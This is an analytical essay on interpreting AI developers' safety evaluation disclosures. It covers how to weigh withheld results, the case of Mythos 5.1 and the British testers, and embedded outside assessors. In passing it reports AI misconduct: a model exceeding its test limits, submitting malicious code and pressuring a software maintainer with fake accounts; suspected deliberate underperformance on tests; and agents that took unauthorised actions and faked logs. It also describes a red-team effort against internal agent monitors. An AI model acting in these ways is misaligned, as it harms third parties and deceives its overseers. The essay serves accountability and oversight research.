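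Human scores help readers judge a result when they have no threshold. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemistry and biology tests and showed that it was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, which made the same results look much less reassuring. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of the six comparisons is unfair to the experts, because they took a harder format of the virology test than Gemini did.

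A model that scores clearly below experts on a written test is easier to judge safe, so a developer that leaves out the human score gives up one of the simplest arguments for safety. Beating the experts doesn't show that the model is dangerous, for the reasons given above, but the developer then needs another argument for safety, and readers can ask what it is.

Reed and colleagues also measured how often developers reported such details. They compared three of the most detailed cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. At least one card met 16 of the 23 criteria fully or in part. But individual tests met fewer. The best-reported tests met 11 of the criteria that applied to them in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards, and five in Google DeepMind's.

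None of the three cards met the other seven criteria. They lacked an example question, a full account of elicitation, and a concrete description of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion about the model's abilities. The last omission is the most serious, because readers can't tell whether any result would have counted against that conclusion.

The researchers helped write STREAM, so they were scoring the model cards against their own idea of good reporting. They also chose companies that were among the most open. To limit bias, they discussed every score as a group and sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed over time.

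### Who tested, and what they could see

"The testers found nothing" is much stronger evidence if they had a month and a version of the model without safeguards than if they had a weekend and the public product. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) looked for such details in 20 evaluation reports published by developers and outside testers between 2023 and 2025. Only seven gave any information about the testers' access, computing power or time. Three mentioned how the organisation chose its testers, what conflicts of interest they had or what their contracts said. Even those three mostly described the people who provided human scores for comparison, not the main testing team.

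No report specified when its findings would go out of date. A result for one version of a model may not hold after further training or with new tools, so readers need to know which changes would require a new test.

Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, not how good the testing was. A report that said nobody had reviewed its methods, and explained why, could get full marks on that point. When a report scores low, readers can't rule out that the testers were biased or rushed, but the score doesn't show that they were. One expert they interviewed said that reports often lack these details because the writers are short of time or believe that the technical description is enough.

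Outside testing isn't always enough to support a safety claim. Outside testers work with a developer's permission, and those who hope to be invited back have a reason to be gentle. Readers can allow for this if they know who paid for the testing and who could block publication of the results.

Details about testing need little space, as SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows by giving its timeline in three sentences. SecureBio received access on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, got updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. Readers can tell from these dates that the testers had a week with the updated versions before delivering the final report.

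### What the latest cards add

OpenAI now concedes that its models reach several danger thresholds it once argued they fell short of. In its November 2026 card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. Astra, but not Sol, also meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

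When a developer says that its model is dangerous, weak elicitation is no longer a reason to doubt the conclusion, since better testing could only make the model look more capable. The claim that the model is safe to release then depends on its safeguards, so the most important details are the attackers' skill and how many attempts they had. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against a fixed set of jailbreaks. Half of them came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, which matters because a model may learn to resist only the attacks it was trained on. The conclusion that Sol falls short of "High" for self-improvement is still a claim that a model lacks a capability, so it needs a threshold and an account of elicitation to support it.

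OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also lists the tests behind the company's biology, hacking and self-improvement decisions separately from "additional informational assessments". This partly answers the complaint that readers couldn't tell which tests mattered. But a developer can identify those tests without saying which scores would have changed its decisions.

The GPT-6.2 system card gives the size of at least one small test. According to Stephen Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the card describes an exploratory biology test in which a model predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If each result were a single yes-or-no question and the model got about half right, the margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points either way. Results from the same academic may also resemble one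 another, which would widen the margin.

OpenAI warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones because its tests, graders and policies change. When a new card includes an older model's score for comparison, that score may come from a later version of the older model. OpenAI also had to correct GPT-6 Astra's results on a health test 19 days after publication because it had set the test up wrongly. A detailed description of the set-up gives outsiders a chance to catch wrong numbers, including those that are honest mistakes.

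Some doubts would remain even if OpenAI published everything. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, and its scores on the "High" biology tests fell slightly. Mowshowitz worries that the model may be deliberately underperforming. The small drop could also be due to chance or a real loss of ability, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

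Readers need to know which version of a model a safety result describes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology and hacking tasks. A reader who applied a Mythos result to Fable would overestimate what the public can do with it, while a reader who applied a Fable result to Mythos would underestimate what Mythos's users can do.

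Since February 2026 Anthropic has also put less weight on thresholds that a model either crosses or doesn't, and more on an overall judgment of risk. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the company now publishes regular risk reports on all its models alongside the cards. A reader who finds a detail missing from a card should therefore check the latest risk report before concluding that Anthropic withheld it. An overall judgment is harder to prove wrong than a rigid threshold, though it may be wiser. Reed and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which the developer says in advance what evidence would suggest a substantially higher risk but stays free to change its mind.

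Developers still differ in how much they disclose. In *GPT-5.6*, a mid-2026 review, Mowshowitz called an OpenAI card "a light read" and said it lacked many things found in Anthropic's. The audits' criticisms of Google DeepMind and Meta concern models from 2024 and 2025, so they aren't evidence of what those companies leave out now.

### Why developers leave details out

The drawbacks of publishing prompts also apply to example questions. Reed and colleagues suggest further reasons for the gaps they found. Describing elicitation might reveal commercially valuable methods. A developer that weighs all its evidence together may find it hard to say in advance which result would change its conclusion. Or a developer may not have thought to include a detail.

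None of these reasons explains why a card would omit the number of trials, the version tested or an expert score that the test's creators have already published.

If a developer shows sensitive details only to an independent third party, Reed and colleagues want that party to say publicly whether the testing followed good practice. STREAM gives a developer credit for an omitted detail if the developer says it is sensitive and a third party vouches for it. Readers still can't check the claim themselves, but they can ask what the third party saw, who paid it and whether it was free to disagree.

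## Testing the reasons developers give for withholding

A developer can withhold evaluation details for a reason unrelated to what they show, or use that same reason as an excuse. Outsiders can't see the motive, but they can check how well the stated reason explains what the developer did.

### Reasons that don't imply a bad result

Some details would help attackers. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software during a hacking test, publishing the full transcript would reveal that flaw to criminals before anyone could fix it. The developer has to withhold the transcript even if the test results were exactly what it hoped for.

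Publishing test questions can also spoil them for evaluating later models. Experts may need months to write good replacements, so outsiders would learn more about one model but less about its successors.

Trade secrets can leak through details that look harmless. An evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out the model's size and design, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators who review several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit let them withhold sensitive commercial information if publishing it would do harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

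Lawyers may tell a company facing a lawsuit to say nothing about its tests, even those that would help its case. One public statement invites questions about everything else, and an honest mistake in it can lead to an accusation of deception. For example, OpenAI's changing explanations for deleting its book datasets led to a long fight over its lawyers' messages.

A government restriction can take the decision away from the developer. In June 2026 the United States temporarily stopped foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The German broadcaster DW reported two weeks later that the government had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations". OpenAI reportedly limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Officials may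 also ask a company not to explain a restriction.

Writing up tests also takes time. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ran to more than 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. A hurried card may contain errors that mislead readers more than a short delay would.

### What a good reason does to the likelihood ratio

Suppose an outsider knows that a developer ran a test and withheld the result, citing security. If the reason is genuine, the developer would have withheld a good result as well. If it is an excuse, suppose the developer behaves like firm A, which hides 90% of bad results and 30% of good ones. Where h is the chance that the reason is genuine:

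likelihood ratio = [h + 0.9 × (1 − h)] / [h + 0.3 × (1 − h)]

| Chance that the reason is genuine | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a bad result, starting from 29% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 55% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 37% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 30% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 29% |

A genuine reason can bring the ratio down to 1 but no lower. At 1, withholding the details is not evidence for or against the developer.

The formula works only if a genuine reason applies equally to good and bad results, and security reasons often don't. If a model gave no useful help with a weapon, the transcript contains little that is dangerous. Suppose an honest developer withholds transcripts after 80% of the tests in which its model helped and 10% of those in which it didn't. The ratio is then 8, and learning that a transcript was withheld raises a reader's estimate of the chance that the model helped from 29% to 76%. A reader who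 believes the developer's explanation can therefore still conclude that the model is probably dangerous.

Government restrictions can reveal capability in the same way if officials restrict only the most capable models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that a June 2026 executive order provides for the US government to preview certain models before anyone else, and that a classified threshold determines which ones. If outsiders learned that a model was above the threshold, they would know that officials considered it powerful, but not how it performed on any particular test.

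### Five checks

Outsiders can check a developer's reason for withholding by asking five questions. The ratios in this table are illustrative. Each row starts from a 50% chance that the reason is genuine, which gives a ratio of 1.5, and applies one check by itself.

| Question | Ratio if the answer supports the reason | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reason cover this item? | 1.5 | 3 |
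| Does the developer also withhold this kind of detail when it is flattering? | 1.05 | 3 |
| Would a summary or a private showing have done the same harm? | 1.5 | 3 |
| Has the reason stayed the same? | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Does the timing fit? | 1 | 3 |

Security is a good reason to withhold the prompts from a weapons test, but attackers learn nothing useful from the number of trials. If the developer withholds that number too, security doesn't explain the omission, so the ratio goes back to 3, as if the developer had given no reason.

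A developer's publicity can contradict its reasons for withholding results. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores on a hacking test of 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic later said that a new model's score on this test was too dangerous to publish, readers would have good grounds for doubt, though it could still reasonably withhold the test's tasks. Leaks can also support a developer's reasons. Suppose a leak shows that a developer withheld two flattering results of the kind it says it never publishes. A firm with firm A's habits would withhold both only 9% of the time, so the reason is probably genuine and the ratio falls to 1.05.

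A developer worried about revealing details can usually still publish a one-line summary, and would want to if the result were good. It can also show sensitive material to a few people. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest document rooms on company premises, accounts that deactivate automatically, and interfaces that let evaluators study a model's inner workings without getting a copy. They think such measures can probably deal with the security risks, though some of the more advanced tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use. If a developer could easily have offered a summary or private access but offered neither, its worry about the details doesn't explain why it withheld both.

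A developer with a genuine reason can usually repeat it. Suppose a reason has a 50% chance of being genuine, and developers change genuine reasons 10% of the time and excuses 40% of the time. If the reason changes, the chance that it is genuine falls to 20% and the ratio rises to 2.1. If it stays the same, the ratio falls only to 1.3, because a careful company can repeat an excuse. Developers can also change their explanation honestly, for example when a government lifts a restriction.

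If the developer decided to withhold a result before the stated reason existed, that reason can't explain the decision, and the ratio is 3. If the developer committed to withholding the result before running the test, the result can't have influenced the decision, and the ratio is 1. Many cases fall in between. For instance, a shortage of time explains a card that is two weeks late much better than one that is six months late.

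The checks overlap, so readers shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios. Once readers know that a reason is an excuse, further failed checks add nothing, and what they can infer depends on how often the developer withholds good and bad results. Firm B hides 90% of bad results and 85% of good ones, so even if its excuse is exposed, withholding is only 1.06 times as likely when the results are bad. A false excuse shows that the company was dishonest about its motive, but that motive may have been laziness or disorganisation rather than a wish to hide bad results.

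### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1, a version of the same model, to vetted users only (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, before the release, although comparable US organisations had received it. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, and Anthropic gave no public explanation. Outsiders therefore had no stated reason to check and could only compare possible ones.

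Anthropic may have feared what AISI would find. A month earlier, AISI had reported that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026).

But Anthropic did publish unwelcome findings. It reported in the new model's card that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. In October it also published its own study of the Mythos 5 incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside AISI's. A company determined to hide bad results would probably have done neither, though it controls the wording only of its own reports, not AISI's.

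Another possibility is that Anthropic no longer trusted AISI's test environment. AISI deliberately left internet access on during the July tests, and it has since done a lot of work on security. But AISI had also caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions. OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time, a government spokesperson said in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

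British officials suspected that American companies were deferring to the Trump administration. The early evidence was circumstantial. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that since at least July, Washington had been "dictating" who could use new models. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations and that the company was working with the government to widen access. This restriction doesn't fully explain AISI's exclusion, because AISI had tested Mythos 5 in July, weeks after Washington let that model return to a limited set of US organisations.

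Better evidence emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The request reportedly also covered the models both companies had launched on September 22 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Because the request went to both companies, it is hard to explain by anything in Anthropic's test results.

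US pressure is now the most likely explanation, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it decided the Mythos 5.1 case. Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request, and Anthropic declined to comment. The timing is also uncertain. If the White House first made its request after September 1, the request can't explain a decision Anthropic made before then. The official's remark about "every new frontier model" suggests the policy was older, but AISI's access to GPT-6 Astra is evidence against that, unless US officials had already finished testing Astra.

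A reader might think there is a 70% chance that Washington decided whether to exclude AISI, and otherwise expect Anthropic to behave like firm A. AISI's exclusion would then be very weak evidence that Anthropic had something to hide, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

Excluding AISI weakened the case for the model's safety, no matter who was responsible. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. AISI could test Fable 5.1 after its release like anyone else, but the public version's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities.

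In October the administration dropped its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but he wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). Outsiders can test the explanation by checking whether AISI gets later Mythos models before their release. If Anthropic kept refusing without Washington's objection, US pressure would no longer be enough to explain the refusal.

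### A late card and a missing one

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published a report, according to Nolan and Kahn. In mid-April it published a short card, which critics said lacked detail.

A lack of time would be a weak reason for Google to withhold the details. Google had time to announce that the model led "common benchmarks by meaningful margins", and it already had safety results that it could have summarized. In 2023 it had also promised the White House that it would publish safety reports for every major new model more powerful than existing ones. Its later Seoul commitments allow exceptions for risk and commercial secrets, but not for a shortage of time. Google also didn't answer when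 Fortune asked whether it had given the model to British or American government testers, although AISI had received earlier Gemini models.

Yet the delay was only weak evidence of a bad result. Earlier that year, OpenAI had released Deep Research weeks before publishing its card. When developers often publish late, good results are almost as likely to be late as bad ones.

The results that Google eventually published were somewhat uncomfortable, since the model beat human experts on three of the six chemistry and biology tests that Reed and colleagues examined. They do not support a guess, made in early April, that Google was hiding a disaster. But people had been using the model for weeks before the results were published, which a promise to publish with each release is meant to prevent.

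When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate system card because it was "not a frontier model".

This is a fairly good reason for leaving out dangerous capability evaluations. OpenAI released o3, a stronger model, in the same month and published a detailed report on it. A weaker model is unlikely to be much more help with a biological weapon than a stronger one that is already available. The rule also depends on how capable a model is overall, so OpenAI could have applied it before seeing any safety results.

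But the reason doesn't apply to tests of behaviour, because a less capable model can be easier to misuse. TechCrunch later reported that SplxAI, an AI security firm, had run about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than the older GPT-4o. So a card could have helped businesses choose between the two models, even though neither was at the frontier. The findings don't show that OpenAI knew about the problem and hid it.

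Each developer can also define "frontier" for itself. A developer that decides which models count only after testing them could exempt the ones with embarrassing results. Outsiders could rule this out if the developer published its definition before testing and applied it to every release.

### A government that withholds its tests

Governments withhold evaluation details too. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that on August 4, 2026 the Trump administration told a handful of companies it would not publish its new framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced AI models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the public wouldn't learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the reviewers use, or which "trusted partners" get early access to models.

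The government has a serious argument for some of this secrecy. A description of how it tests a model's hacking ability could help people plan attacks. If the threshold for review were public, a developer might design a model to fall just below it, and foreign governments could see which abilities most worried American officials.

The Cato Institute accepts that the government should keep some details classified but argues that it could have withheld only those details. Attackers would gain little from a definition of "covered model" or general criteria for a review. The secrecy also seems to have been selective, since officials told companies they were planning a public event to promote the framework. Officials had briefed a few firms in private, and Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for reviews they knew too little about.

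The reason therefore fails several checks. Even so, the secrecy is weak evidence that the framework is bad, because governments often classify sound security procedures as well as poor ones. The Cato Institute is right that secrecy leaves room for speculation about cronyism, but that speculation isn't evidence of cronyism.

If a developer announces that the US government reviewed its model under the framework, this adds very little to the case for the model's safety, because outsiders don't know what the reviewers tested, what would have counted as a failure, or what they found. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a letter in which organisations from both left and right asked the administration to release the framework. They warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust.

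### Weaknesses in cryptography

A much better case for secrecy arose in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and software updates, and had told the US government. In a joint statement on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research, but the companies announced no pause in their statement.

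The security reason clearly applies to the details here. Organisations can take years to replace a cryptographic method, so a published attack could help criminals and spies for a long time. The companies published a summary, so the public knows that the weaknesses exist, and they showed the findings to officials. The withheld details would also make the companies look good by showing how capable their models are. It is too early to say whether the companies will keep giving the same reason.

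The secrecy is therefore almost no evidence that the companies are covering up a failure. The companies' own disclosures are still alarming, because they show that AI models can help find weaknesses in systems that nearly everyone relies on.

The companies' claim that there is no immediate threat is harder to assess. Outsiders can't check it yet because they don't know which systems are affected or how much computing power an attack would need. Both companies have good reasons to withhold those facts, but they also have an interest in keeping the public calm.

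The case for secrecy will also weaken as people fix the affected systems. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI could set a date for reviewing what they can release. They could also seal a description of the findings now, so that outsiders can later check whether the weaknesses were as limited as the companies said.

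## What independent evaluators' reports add

A developer with a good reason to keep test details secret can still let a trustworthy outsider examine them and report. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders study the evidence and publish their conclusions.

Other industries have long had outside inspectors on site. Charnock and colleagues point out that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't process animals for food without a federal inspector present. Those inspectors have a legal right to be there, but AI evaluators mostly need the developer's permission, so readers of their reports need to know what the developer let them see and publish.

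### What a clean report is worth

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer has a serious safety problem, and that an evaluator would find and publish such a problem 80% of the time. The evaluator's report mentions no serious problem. This could happen because the evaluator missed one (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06) or because there was none (0.7), so the chance of a serious problem falls to:

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70) = 8%

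Now suppose the developer can delete findings without telling anyone, and deletes three adverse findings in four. Only 20% of serious problems then reach the public, and the chance of a problem after a clean report is:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.70) = 26%

The evaluator is just as skilled in both cases, but in the second its clean report is hardly any comfort.

| What the evaluator can find and publish | Serious problems that reach the public | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
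|---|---|---|
| Finds 80%, publishes all of them | 80% | 8% |
| Finds 40%, publishes all of them | 40% | 20% |
| Finds 80%, developer secretly deletes three in four | 20% | 26% |
| Can't examine the area at all | 0% | 30% |

If the developer can block a whole report but not delete parts of it, and blocks only bad ones, a published clean report still supports the 8% figure. The sign of trouble is then a missing report, which outsiders will notice only if they know that an assessment took place.

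Deletions mislead readers less if the evaluator can disclose them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers have only a narrow right to redact, and that evaluators say whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. Suppose the developer in the example still deletes three in four adverse findings, and also removes important material for harmless reasons in 30% of the assessments that found nothing serious. If the evaluator must flag every important deletion, the chance of a serious problem is again 8% after a clean report without a flag, but 49% after a clean report with one.

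The flag loses most of its value if harmless redactions are routine. If the developer removed important material from 90% of the assessments that found nothing serious, the chance of a serious finding after a flagged report would be 27%, close to where it started.

Evaluators can also check what a developer removes from its own reports. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) also read the unredacted text of a later report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage Anthropic's work, and its review covered the redactions in the public version.

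### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. METR (2026) reported that the employee found several new weaknesses, that Anthropic had since fixed some of them, and that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report. Anthropic received the full 26-page account, while only some METR staff received a copy, and theirs was redacted.

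Readers can infer very little from the missing technical details. A precise description of a gap in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade the system, so METR had reason to omit that description whether the gap was minor or serious. METR's published judgment of how much the weaknesses mattered is more useful.

The public account also leaves out whether METR tested what happens after the monitors raise an alarm, such as whether staff review it in time. One person had three weeks and covered only part of the system, so METR probably didn't test this. The omission is no reason to think that Anthropic handles alarms well or badly.

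At about the same time, METR was running a larger exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies could decide which pieces of their non-public information METR disclosed, but METR didn't need their approval to publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where the text notes it, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues observe that the report leaves out some supporting context without marking each gap. A reader who trusts METR can assume that the unmarked gaps are minor.

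### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits so that they could address limitations in earlier drafts of their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million message board entries to examine. According to Charnock and colleagues, the two organizations had to delegate much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

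OpenAI had the right to remove non-public details of the agents' secret messages and faked logs from the report, but the public can still read about both. That right gives readers a reason to worry about what may be missing, but it doesn't make the damaging findings that were published less credible.

The significance of a gap in this report depends on where it falls. Readers can't infer anything about OpenAI's safeguards from the lack of a finding about them, because they were outside the investigation. If the report doesn't mention some type of behaviour by the agents during the 18 days it covers, that is only modest evidence that it didn't happen, because the AI tools could have missed it among more than a million entries and the investigators had no direct access to the model or the infrastructure data. Readers can tell these cases apart because the investigators described their access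 limits and the significance of the redactions.

### Anthropic's new terms

Until autumn 2026, Anthropic had more power over what METR published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could veto their review and redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process, so the veto gives little reason to doubt this review. It would matter more to someone counting favourable reviews, who couldn't know whether Anthropic had blocked others. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could more easily spot weak reasoning than missing facts.

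On October 15 Anthropic announced that it would give six METR employees employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Charnock and colleagues describe similar limits that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed. Under his proposal, the company could remove information that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

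The first big test came three weeks later, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. AP (2026) reported the answer as around twice the pace of a year earlier. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports more carefully that most of the METR staff involved thought this was likely for the models' abilities on well-specified tasks.

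METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

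These redactions were limited to commercial secrets, but they still removed a lot. Almost any good evidence of how a company speeds up its research is commercially sensitive, so a right to remove commercial secrets can cover most of a report on that subject. It would cover much less of a report on, say, whether a model deceives its users.

The redactions are weak evidence that Anthropic was hiding a danger, because its reason for them fits the material removed and METR was free to state its overall view of the risk. But readers have to take that view largely on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Another competent team could have read the same evidence differently.

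A companion report shows what access can add even when the public can't see the evidence. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by a significant amount, but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure "plausible", although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it omitted how close the estimate was to twofold.

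METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review too, so the disagreement is some evidence that unwelcome judgments can still be published.

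### OpenAI's four assessors

In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

If an assessor has published nothing after a few weeks, it may still be working, or OpenAI may have used its right to request a delay so that it can fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. Both explanations become less convincing as the months pass. Assessors could help by announcing when they finished and how long any delay would last, without revealing anything about the flaw.

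Four assessors are more likely than one to find a given problem, provided their scopes overlap. But four reports of no problems are weaker evidence than they seem if OpenAI redacted the same subject from all of them, or if none of the four agreements covered it.

### A promise missing from twelve frameworks

These arrangements are new. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues checked whether twelve developers had promised in their safety frameworks to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. All twelve scored 0%. The score measures only written promises, so it doesn't show that any of the companies had suppressed a report.

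Anthropic and OpenAI have since improved their practice, but mainly through agreements with particular evaluators. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues still considered it a priority for future arrangements to guarantee that developers can't block evaluators' findings.

A company can let an agreement with one evaluator lapse and choose another on different terms. Putting the promise in a framework would make it harder to drop and, for large developers in California, legally enforceable.

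### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, thinks evaluators should aim to publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" developers' safety claims, at least for the risk of losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should spend less effort checking claims and more producing evidence, as scientists do.

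She expects three benefits. Companies could learn enough about one another's safety methods to try them, which is hard to do privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast than company employees do, could help set standards. Finally, readers could judge the evaluators, because it is hard to tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one when only the verdict is published.

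The third benefit affects how much readers can learn from a clean report. The 80% in the example was invented, and readers of a real report have to estimate how likely the evaluator was to find a problem. That is much easier if the evaluator publishes its methods, the records it searched and the tests it tried. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a related point about the October arrangement, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

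Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete transparency impossible. The Hugging Face report included an appendix on methods but not the investigators' prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret its findings about as well as she can. Readers can't do the same with METR's November assessment, because they lack most of the best evidence.

Requiring evaluators to publish everything could also backfire. Charnock and colleagues warn that, while participation is voluntary, more detailed reports may make developers less willing to take part. Evaluators might then be free to publish everything they see but be shown less. Whether that is better depends on the question. A trusted evaluator's word may be enough for a yes-or-no matter, such as whether a company ran a promised test. The public loses much more by getting only the verdict when experts could disagree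 about what the evidence means, as with the speed of AI research.

### Do companies act on the findings?

Even a detailed report on a problem doesn't show that anyone fixed it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports that governments, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Stephen Casper and his co-authors identified 179 findings of significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them (86%).

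A response counted only if it was a concrete step, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company announced and credited to the finding. A company that fixed a flaw quietly, or whose fix appears only in the evaluator's report, would count as not having responded. This matters because companies sometimes act without much publicity. During the March pilot, for example, METR recorded that Anthropic fixed one flaw in less than a day.

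The study is therefore much stronger evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. The public record shows responses to 25 of the 179 findings (14%), but companies may have acted on any number of the others. If they announced and credited one fix in five, they would have made about 125 fixes. The Belfer Center researchers accordingly conclude that there is "limited public evidence" that developers respond consistently.

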